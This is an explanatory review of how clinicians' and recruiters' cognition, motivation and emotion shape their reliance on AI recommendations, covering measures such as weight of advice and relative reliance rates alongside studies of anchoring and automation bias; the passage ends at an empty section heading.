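# How Thinking, Motivation and Emotion Shape the Use of AI Recommendations in Medicine and Hiring

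## How an AI recommendation enters a clinical or hiring decision

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation, score or ranking to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, suggest diagnoses and sort patients by urgency. Employers use them to rate and rank applications. Many of the newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned its rules from data. Their output is sometimes wrong, and the clinician or recruiter who receives it remains responsible for the decision. What happens to the patient or candidate therefore depends partly on the software and partly on the psychology of the person who handles its output.

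Researchers in this field distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person relies on a system when their decision follows its recommendation or moves towards it. Overreliance means following an incorrect recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. Trust is the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to error.

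### A scan and a resume

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how AI recommendations entered screening decisions in the GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third settled any disagreement. None of them saw the AI's output. If they decided not to call the woman back for further tests but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan and saw the regions the AI had marked.

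A senior reader on the panel knows before she opens the mammogram that the software flagged it and that her colleagues found nothing. Before deciding, she looks at the marked region, searches for the same spot in the other view of the breast, and checks the woman's earlier mammograms for changes. These last two checks address complaints that radiologists made in interviews for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*. They said that some marks had no matching abnormality in another view and that the software could not compare a mammogram with previous ones. If the panel recalls the woman, further tests will show whether the flag was right. If it doesn't, neither the woman nor the reader hears anything more unless a tumour appears later.

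Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll administrator. Software compares each resume with the job description, rates it out of 100, and lists the applicants for the recruiter from highest to lowest. Some way down the list, the recruiter opens a resume rated 58. The applicant has six years of relevant experience, a two-year gap and a job title the recruiter doesn't recognise. He cannot tell how much the gap lowered the rating. He could read the resume closely or ring the applicant, but instead he goes back to the resume rated 91. The applicant rated 58 gets a standard rejection letter, and the shortlist goes to the hiring manager, who hires one person from it.

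In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) studied recruiters who saw algorithmic recommendations alongside resumes. They start from two opposite reactions described in earlier research: a general distrust of algorithms, coupled with a preference for human recommendations, and overconfidence in the system's output.

The software enters the two decisions at different points. The senior reader saw the AI's opinion after colleagues had judged the scan without it, while the recruiter saw a ranking before he had read any applications. AI can also come first in medicine. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, radiologists worked through a list of chest X-rays that AI had sorted before anyone opened an image. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes several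 arrangements, including one in which the AI's marks appear over the scan while the radiologist reads it.

### Where thinking, motivation and emotion come in

Cognitive factors concern how a person takes in, weighs and remembers information. Motivational factors are what the person wants from the decision, such as to be right, save effort, avoid blame or keep control over their own work. Affective factors are emotions and moods. These may come from the decision itself, as with the dread of missing a cancer, or from something unrelated, such as a bad night or a quarrel at home.

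These factors can also be grouped in other ways. Knop, Weber and colleagues, in *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, distinguish social factors such as trust, psychological ones such as personality and cognitive ones such as biases. Their scheme has no separate category for motivation, which is awkward for a subject in which blame and professional standing matter so much. Categories overlap in any scheme, though. Fear of a complaint, for example, is both an emotion and a reason to act.

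Cognitive factors can act before the person has looked at anything. A flag on a scan or a low rank on a resume creates an expectation, and the reader tends to find what fits it. Kottler, whom Knowable Magazine interviewed about AI in radiology, describes believing a false alarm and believing a false all-clear as the same problem, because in both cases the software changes the radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist noticing. Once the recommendation is on the screen, it also affects attention and memory. The radiologist looks longer at the marked region than at the rest of the breast, and the rating of 58 makes the two-year gap more conspicuous than the six years of experience.

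Motivation can most clearly affect the next step, checking the recommendation. Getting a second view, finding an earlier scan or making a phone call takes time, and the software has already supplied an answer. Whether the person checks depends on how much they want to be right, how many cases are waiting and whether they enjoy hard thinking. Motivation also matters when they commit to a decision. A radiologist who dismisses a flag may have to defend that choice if the woman turns out to have cancer, and a recruiter who shortlists a candidate scored 58 over one scored 91 may have to explain why to the hiring manager. Both may also resent a machine's recommendation that contradicts their judgment.

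Emotion can affect any of these steps, particularly when the reader disagrees with the recommendation and after the outcome, if there is one. During a disagreement, a confident reader may feel irritated and an unsure one alarmed. After the outcome, a radiologist is likely to remember one missed cancer longer than a hundred false marks that she rightly ignored, and that memory will affect how she treats the next mark.

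### What the two settings allow people to learn

In medicine, clinicians often find out what the right answer was. A recalled patient has more imaging and, where necessary, a biopsy, so the panel can learn fairly soon whether the software was right. Feedback on a decision not to recall is slower and less complete. A cancer that the panel dismissed may surface between screening rounds or at the next one, perhaps years later and at a different hospital. The screening programme can still review the old scan to judge whether the reader should have seen the cancer.

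Recruiters get much less feedback on their decisions than clinicians do. An employer learns how its recruits perform only after months, and through appraisals that reflect the manager's preferences as well as the work. Nobody observes how a rejected candidate would have performed. If the software underrates a good applicant and the recruiter follows it, no later event will expose the mistake, whereas an overrated applicant who is hired will show it by performing poorly. Nearly all the errors that come to light are therefore overratings, so experience can teach a recruiter to doubt high ratings but almost nothing about low ones. An accuracy figure that a vendor calculates from hired staff alone also misses the good applicants who were underrated and rejected.

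Researchers need to know the right answer before they can call a decision overreliance or underreliance. In a diagnostic experiment, they can get it from a biopsy result. In a hiring experiment, they usually have to decide it themselves, for instance by writing resumes so that one plainly fits the job better. A finding that recruiters followed bad advice therefore depends on the researchers' judgment of who deserved the interview.

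In both settings, someone other than the decision-maker bears most of the harm from a wrong decision. A patient suffers the effects of a missed tumour, or the worry and tests that follow an unnecessary recall. A rejected candidate loses a chance of work and rarely finds out why. A bad hire also harms the employer, which gives the recruiter a reason to worry more about wrongly accepting someone than about wrongly rejecting someone. A radiologist probably worries more about missing a cancer, although recalling too many healthy women is also a problem for a screening programme.

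Checking an AI recommendation takes time, so the time available for each case matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of AI in British breast screening, uses average times from earlier work of 25 seconds for a single radiologist's read and 132 seconds for an arbitration read. A senior reader on an arbitration panel thus has about five times as long to question a mark as a radiologist going through the ordinary list. In hiring, a popular job can bring far more applications than anyone could read carefully, which is also when an employer has most reason to buy ranking software.

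### The judge-advisor experiment and the weight of advice

To find out how advice affects a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant, or "judge", therefore makes a first judgement, receives advice from an adviser, and then makes a final judgement, which may be the same as the first. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) traces this design to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The adviser was originally a person, but experiments with an AI system as the adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

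When the judgement is a number, such as a drug dose or the probability that a lesion is malignant, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a physician estimates the probability of malignancy at 40%, the software estimates it at 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the software's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the software's. A negative weight means she moved away from the software's estimate, and a weight above 1 means she went past it.

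People usually give advice less than half the weight in their final judgment. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that the average weight was 32% when experimenters' descriptions suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when they were neutral and 48% when they suggested a high-quality one. They treat 50% as the sensible benchmark because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. That benchmark suits advisers who are about as good as the person they advise. The best weight would be higher for software that is clearly more accurate than its user.

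If the advice equals the first judgement, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are close, a tiny adjustment produces a huge ratio. Researchers deal with this by dropping small gaps, cutting off extreme values or fitting one weight to all the data at once, and the choice can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which a company's AI system had the highest weight of three kinds of adviser under one method and the lowest under another. Fitting one weight to the pooled data gave 0.65 for the company's AI, 0.55 for the participant's personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. Averaging each participant's own ratios, without gaps below five units and with ratios limited to the range from 0 to 1, gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

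Large gaps between people's own estimates and the advice explain much of this. Suppose someone ignores advice that is 10 units from their estimate and moves 32 units towards advice that is 40 units away. The two weights are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to the same two points, has a slope of about 0.75 because the larger gap has more influence on the fit. A headline that people give AI "more weight than experts" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

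A more basic limit is that the formula does not include the true probability, so it does not measure whether the advice made an estimate more accurate. The physician's move from 40% to 50%, a weight of 0.5, brought her closer to the truth if 58% of lesions in the same group are malignant, but took her further away if the figure is 35%.

### Two rates for yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions, such as whether to recall a patient or interview an applicant, are yes-or-no, so a person can't move partway toward the AI's answer. Researchers can count how often people switch to that answer, but the count, like the weight of advice, doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates instead.

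Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases in which the person corrected their answer after seeing the advice, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

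An invented example shows how the rates determine accuracy. A radiologist and an AI system each judge 100 scans. Both are right on 56, only the radiologist on 14, only the AI on 24, and neither on 6. Alone, the radiologist is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. In this example, she never changes an answer when the AI agrees with her. This was nearly true of the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), who changed 9 of 3,399 such answers.

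| Before the advice | Scans | Right at the end, both rates 50% | Right at the end, both rates 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the radiologist right | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 94 |

With both rates at 50%, she scores 75%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give the same score on average. With both at 100%, she scores 94%, because neither she nor the AI had the right answer on the last six scans. Her final score is 56, plus 24 times her relative AI reliance, plus 14 times her relative self-reliance. If the two rates are equal, they must exceed 63% for her to beat the AI. Schemmer and colleagues set this demanding standard, calling reliance appropriate only when person and AI together outperform each of them alone.

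The study's own participants fell short of this standard when they tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The 100 people who received the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, meaning they kept most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong but rejected most of its corrections when they were wrong. Their accuracy went from 55.5% to 53.9%, a negligible change. Because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, some reluctance to follow it was reasonable.

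Studies that report "overreliance" and "underreliance" often count them differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found 10 that judged people by their final answers, whatever they had thought at first, and 10 that used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The two methods can give very different results. In the example, the AI was right on 80 scans, and the radiologist needed correcting on 24 of them. If she accepts the AI's answer on half of those 24, her underreliance is 15% by the first method (12 of 80) and 50% by the second, which counts only the scans on which she needed correcting (12 of 24).

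Calculating the two rates also requires a judgement made before the person sees the AI's recommendation, which 20 of the 22 experiments asked for. A radiologist who reads an image with the AI's marks already on it never forms a separate opinion to record, and neither does a recruiter who starts from a ranked list. The rates are therefore easiest to obtain in experiments and hard to reconstruct from ordinary hospital or company records.

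### Why trust, reliance and accuracy need separate measurements

How much people say they trust an AI system is only loosely related to whether they follow its advice, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between what participants said about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A radiologist, for example, may think poorly of a tool and still recall a woman it flags, because a needless recall does less harm than a missed cancer. A recruiter may think highly of his software and still overrule it for an applicant whose previous employer he knows.

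Reliance is an equally poor guide to accuracy. At 50% on both rates, the radiologist in the example follows the AI in 19 of their 38 disagreements. Her final accuracy could be anywhere from 61%, if those were the 19 worst cases to follow, to 89%, if they were the 19 best. Her rate of agreement with the AI would be the same either way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on this point by distinguishing between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. These losses need different remedies, because encouragement or a warning might change how often someone follows a system but won't help them recognise a wrong recommendation.

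Accuracy alone is also an incomplete measure. Two radiologists could both end at 80% on the invented scans. The first follows the AI every time, including in the 14 cases where her own answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The second keeps her answer in all 14 of those cases but accepts only 10 of the AI's 24 corrections. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI starts to make more mistakes, the first radiologist's accuracy will fall with it, while the second has at least some record of catching its mistakes.

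Few studies collect all of this. Jackson, Brown and colleagues' *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians with AI support. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured actions such as accepting a recommendation, but only 5 measured all three. Only 2 took place in real clinics. The review required at least 30 decision-makers per study, which tends to exclude close observation of a single workplace. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina's *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022) is an example of such work, a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which were not limited to medicine, 20 used lay people, who were not accountable for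 any patient or candidate.

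## How existing opinions and the order of advice shape the final judgement

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, and software then estimates 40%. Her colleague sees the software's estimate before he looks at the sample. Their final estimates may well differ even though they have the same sample and advice, because only she had an opinion to defend before seeing the advice. Anchoring and confirmation bias can both produce this difference.

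### Starting from the AI's answer or from one's own

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a value or option seen first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it. On one common account, people move away from the number until they reach an answer that seems plausible. If the colleague finds anything from 15% to 35% plausible for this sample, he works down from the software's 40% and settles near 35%. If the software had given 5%, he would have worked up and settled near 15%.

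In hiring, an applicant's place in a ranking can act as the anchor. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, warn that hiring managers who get a ranking before they read the applications might pay attention only to the applicants at the top.

Confirmation bias affects how people judge advice that arrives after they have formed an opinion. They accept advice that agrees with them after little examination, and look for faults in advice that doesn't. The term usually covers both habits, but Health Education England, formerly the training body for the National Health Service, uses "rejection bias" for dismissing an AI recommendation because it contradicts clinical intuition.

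Some preference for advice that agrees with one's own opinion is reasonable. In the earlier invented example of 100 scans, the AI was right 90% of the time when the radiologist agreed with it and 63% of the time when she didn't. She is biased, however, if she checks only the disagreements, or if she demands so much evidence before changing her mind that she rejects most of the AI's corrections. Agreement will also make her more certain about the six scans on which she and the AI made the same mistake.

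The order of advice determines which of these risks is greater. People who see the advice first may never adjust far enough away from it, while those who judge first may defend their own view against a correction they need. They may also anchor on their own estimate because it came first, which would help to explain why people in judge-advisor experiments usually give advice less than half the weight in their final judgement.

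### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias and anchoring separately in the same group of experts. Automation bias means accepting automated output and either not looking for contrary information or discounting it. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when too few cells in the sample come from the tumour. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary a lot.

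Each participant judged 20 images alone, waited two weeks, and then judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and wrong to varying degrees on the rest. Its estimates helped reduce the participants' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

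Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. They counted automation bias when a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate led a participant to fix an earlier mistake. Switching to the AI's side of the threshold therefore hurt accuracy on this measure slightly more often than it helped, even though the average error fell.

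The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. It therefore understates how often participants abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which is what relative self-reliance measures.

For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The participant's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. For the pathologist with 20% against the software's 40%, and leaving out the model's constant, this gives

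0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6

She has moved less than halfway to the advice but has crossed the threshold. If the true figure is 20%, Rosbach and colleagues would also count her answer as automation bias. Their two measures therefore overlap. The weight measures how far estimates moved, and the 7% is how often a move turned a right answer into a wrong one.

A weight of 0.44 doesn't prove that anyone adjusted too little, since it is close to the 50% benchmark for an equally good adviser. The study also had no group that judged the images twice without the AI. A pathologist who looks again after two weeks may come closer to the truth on her own, and so closer to an accurate AI. Some of the 38 errors may be ordinary variation in estimates around 25%. Better evidence of anchoring comes from the cases in which the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the participant's own. Participants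 still moved towards the AI then, though less than when its advice was good.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This fits the idea that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort and that people stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry. Automation bias occurred 19 times in each condition. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be due to chance. A countdown also doesn't closely resemble the pressure pathologists work under, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

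To study experience and confidence, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This avoids extreme values but loses the direction of the change. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves down to 30% scores 0.25, as if she had partly followed the advice. Her ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5.

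On this measure, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The model therefore predicts reliance about 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years in the job than for those with less than five, although only two participants were in the least experienced band. Participants who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. Reliance was 0.08 higher for each point of confidence while using the AI. Participants gave this rating as they submitted each answer, so they may have felt more confident because their answer was close to the AI's figure.

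Other research with clinicians gives some support to these results. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs. In five of the ten studies they reviewed on experience, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts, and in the other five there was no clear relationship.

### When the advice contradicts a diagnosis

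Bashkirova and Krpan studied confirmation bias more directly in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024). They gave mental health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients, along with assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently a patient needs care and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their initial diagnosis. When it didn't match, those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical than others.

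As the example of the 100 scans showed, a preference for agreement isn't always a bias. Accepting a matching recommendation also leaves the person's decision unchanged. The self-described experts' scepticism could be justified if they were right more often, but they may not have the expertise they claim. To separate bias from good sense, a researcher would need to know how often the participants and the advice were each right, and whether participants looked harder for faults in advice they disliked.

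The consequences for patients depend on who made the mistake. If a psychologist correctly sees that a patient is at risk and the AI rates the case as routine, her scepticism about the AI protects the patient. If she has underestimated the risk and the AI hasn't, the same scepticism leaves the patient waiting. If both have underestimated it, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Bashkirova and Krpan note that practitioners may be able to catch faulty recommendations, but question how useful an AI designed to counteract practitioners' own biases would be. Practitioners would be least inclined to accept such an AI's most valuable advice.

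### AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the effect of order directly by giving some doctors AI advice before they judged a case and others the same advice afterwards. The 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. They used a version of GPT-4, a large language model since overtaken by newer ones, with instructions to work as a diagnostic partner.

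In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the system and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, and the AI gave its own assessment. In both groups, the system could then mark where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctors could question the system before submitting a final answer. Physicians scored each answer against a 19-point scheme without knowing which group it came from.

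| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |

Both groups did better with AI (85% and 82%) than doctors without it (75%, based on the AI-second group's first answers). The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The trial also didn't measure how well the AI-first doctors did alone, so any difference in ability between the groups would affect the comparison between the two orders.

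The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would directly affect a patient. On these parts, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The AI-second doctors were still willing to change their answers. After they consulted the AI, their score on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 never discussed a case with the system beyond the required steps, but all 14 changed something in their answers.

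Everett and colleagues also found anchoring in the AI itself. They compared 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases, where the AI had received the doctor's answers with the case, along with instructions to disregard them. A doctor who consults such a system for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back, and confirmation bias will make her more likely to believe it. Software can avoid this by producing its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

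Earlier evidence also favours putting the AI first. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Anchoring can still do harm despite these results. In the trial, the AI alone averaged 87% and the unaided doctors 75%, so anything that pulled the doctors towards the AI's answers was likely to raise their scores. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same pull would lower them.

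Langer and colleagues varied when participants in a hiring task saw a ranking that sorted applicants into high, medium and low fit. The 122 participants, 71% of them students, played hiring managers choosing a sales manager for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they could listen to recordings of six applicants introducing themselves for about a minute each, and then chose one. Some participants saw the ranking before the recordings, some saw it after making a first choice, which they could then change, and some saw no ranking.

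Participants who saw the ranking after their first choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the others, and their belief in their own ability to select staff grew faster over the five rounds. Langer and colleagues had expected this, partly because people might treat a later ranking as feedback on their choice. Such feedback was accurate in this experiment, because the researchers had written the applicants to fit the ranking and had checked in a pre-study that people could tell the three levels apart. In an ordinary company, a recruiter whose poor choice matched a poor ranking could feel just as competent. Because the ranking was never wrong, the experiment cannot show whether judging first helps people to reject a bad ranking.

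### What a judgement-first workflow gains and costs

The main benefit of judging first is an independent second opinion. A radiologist's agreement with the AI adds little if she saw its mark before looking at the scan, because the mark may have led her to agree. If she recorded her own view first, her agreement is better evidence and her disagreement is a useful warning. The hospital can also use these first judgements to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Asking for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. A documented first reading may also affect how jurors view a missed cancer.

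The most obvious drawback of showing the AI's advice second is the extra time. The AI-second doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case on average, against 631 for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six AI-second doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because they removed doctors from only one group. Still, some extra time is hard to avoid when a person has to work out an answer and then reconsider it.

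People who judge first may also reject corrections they need, which matters most when the AI is clearly better than they are. A hospital can reduce this problem by having someone else review the disagreement. In the GEMINI study, the senior readers who reviewed flagged scans knew what their colleagues had decided, but they weren't defending a decision of their own.

In hiring, if a recruiter judged every applicant before seeing the software's ranking, the employer would lose the time savings it bought the software for. The employer could instead ask the recruiter to judge a small random sample before the ranking appears. The sample would include some applicants with low ratings, and the recruiter would read their applications before seeing a rating that might lead him to skip them.

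## Why people accept wrong recommendations without checking them

A recruiter who sees the software's rating before the resume often doesn't check the resume, even though he could. This is one form of automation bias. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots and automated cockpit systems. Researchers later documented it among clinicians who used decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

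### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the software missed

People who worked with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks followed incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies these terms to clinicians, who make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them.

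A physician makes an error of commission if software suggests pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the physician prescribes antibiotics, although the patient's swollen legs and medical history point to heart failure. It is an error of omission if the software marks a shadow on one lung and the physician misses a broken rib that the software didn't mark. In hiring, a recruiter makes an error of commission when he invites an applicant the software rated highly, although the resume plainly lacks a licence the job requires. He makes an error of omission when software that is supposed to flag inconsistent dates flags nothing, and he doesn't notice that two of an applicant's full-time jobs overlap.

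Errors of omission are harder to guard against. A wrong suggestion gives the physician something to check, but she has to search the whole image herself to find what the software missed, so it saves her no time. The GEMINI study avoided the problem by having two people read every mammogram without the AI's output. Most experiments with clinicians and recruiters test errors of commission, because a researcher can plant wrong advice and count how many people take it.

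### When checking seems worth the effort

Checking costs time and effort, and it only helps if the recommendation is wrong and the check exposes the mistake. A person who weighed this up would check when

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a recruiter needs four minutes to read a resume closely, and a close reading would catch half of the software's mistakes. He expects each bad recommendation he accepts to cause two hours of trouble later. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, a close reading saves him 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes on average, which is more than the four minutes it takes. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a close reading saves him only three minutes on average, so he is better off skipping it.

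He has counted only his own trouble, the two hours, and wrongly rejecting an applicant causes him none. If he also counted the applicant's loss, he would check far more often. The same applies to a physician who worries more about her own time than about the patient's extra month on the wrong treatment.

Rare errors also discourage checking through people's experience of it. If software is wrong once in 50 cases and a check exposes half its mistakes, a person finds one mistake in every 100 checks. Someone who checks 20 recommendations a day would find about one mistake per working week, and the other 99 checks would make checking seem a waste of effort.

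A heavy workload makes each check harder to fit in, because four minutes spent on one resume leave less time for the next. It also tires people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people depend more on AI as the amount of information in a task grows. They add that the fatigue of searching through images or text can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted, which is how errors of omission happen. But overloaded people sometimes stop using the AI altogether if using it takes a lot of effort. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect ordinary time pressure to make automation bias worse among clinicians. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, which used a countdown to create time pressure, found only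 limited support for this.

When output is hard to check, checking takes more effort and is less likely to find a mistake. If the software had a 10% error rate and a close reading exposed one in five of its errors, the recruiter's check would save him only 2.4 minutes on average, so he would skip it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A systematic review of clinical decision support, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), also identified the effort of verification as one of the factors that link wrong advice to errors.

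People don't work through this sum for each case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people instead form a general rule about whether and when to follow a system. Such a rule can be sensible on average and still fail in the cases that matter. For example, hiring software that is wrong 5% of the time overall may be wrong 30% of the time about applicants who trained abroad, and a recruiter who never checks its recommendations will follow them just as readily for those applicants.

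### Physicians with wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine on eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared them all, but some participants were told that they came from an AI system and the rest that they came from an experienced radiologist. All participants could magnify the images and adjust the contrast before accepting or rejecting the diagnosis.

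Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists accepted both wrong suggestions and 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues describe those who accepted both as susceptible and those who rejected both as critical. But each person received only two wrong suggestions, so chance alone would produce much the same split. If every radiologist accepted wrong advice half the time, a quarter would accept both suggestions and a quarter would reject both. It is safer to conclude that the radiologists accepted about half of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 62%.

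The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect how often participants got the diagnosis right. The apparent automation bias may therefore be a willingness to accept a suggested diagnosis from anyone. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have reached on their own.

The results fit the idea that people avoid checks that take effort. Wrong advice was more convincing when spotting the mistake took extra work, such as magnifying the image or changing its contrast. Physicians were also less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, but they often didn't reject the advice despite their doubt.

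In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had more reason to be careful, because they had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary resources and, if they wished, recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations had no errors. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

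| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores are averages over six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 23 points.

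The trial shows how much worse physicians did when some of the AI advice was wrong. It doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because both groups had AI advice. Testing that would have required a third group without AI.

Haste is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes per case. Being free to ignore the AI did not protect them either, since about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training taught physicians that such systems make mistakes, but they still had to work through the cases themselves to find out which of six fluent recommendations was wrong. This may be why the training helped less than one would hope.

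### Recruiters with better and worse software

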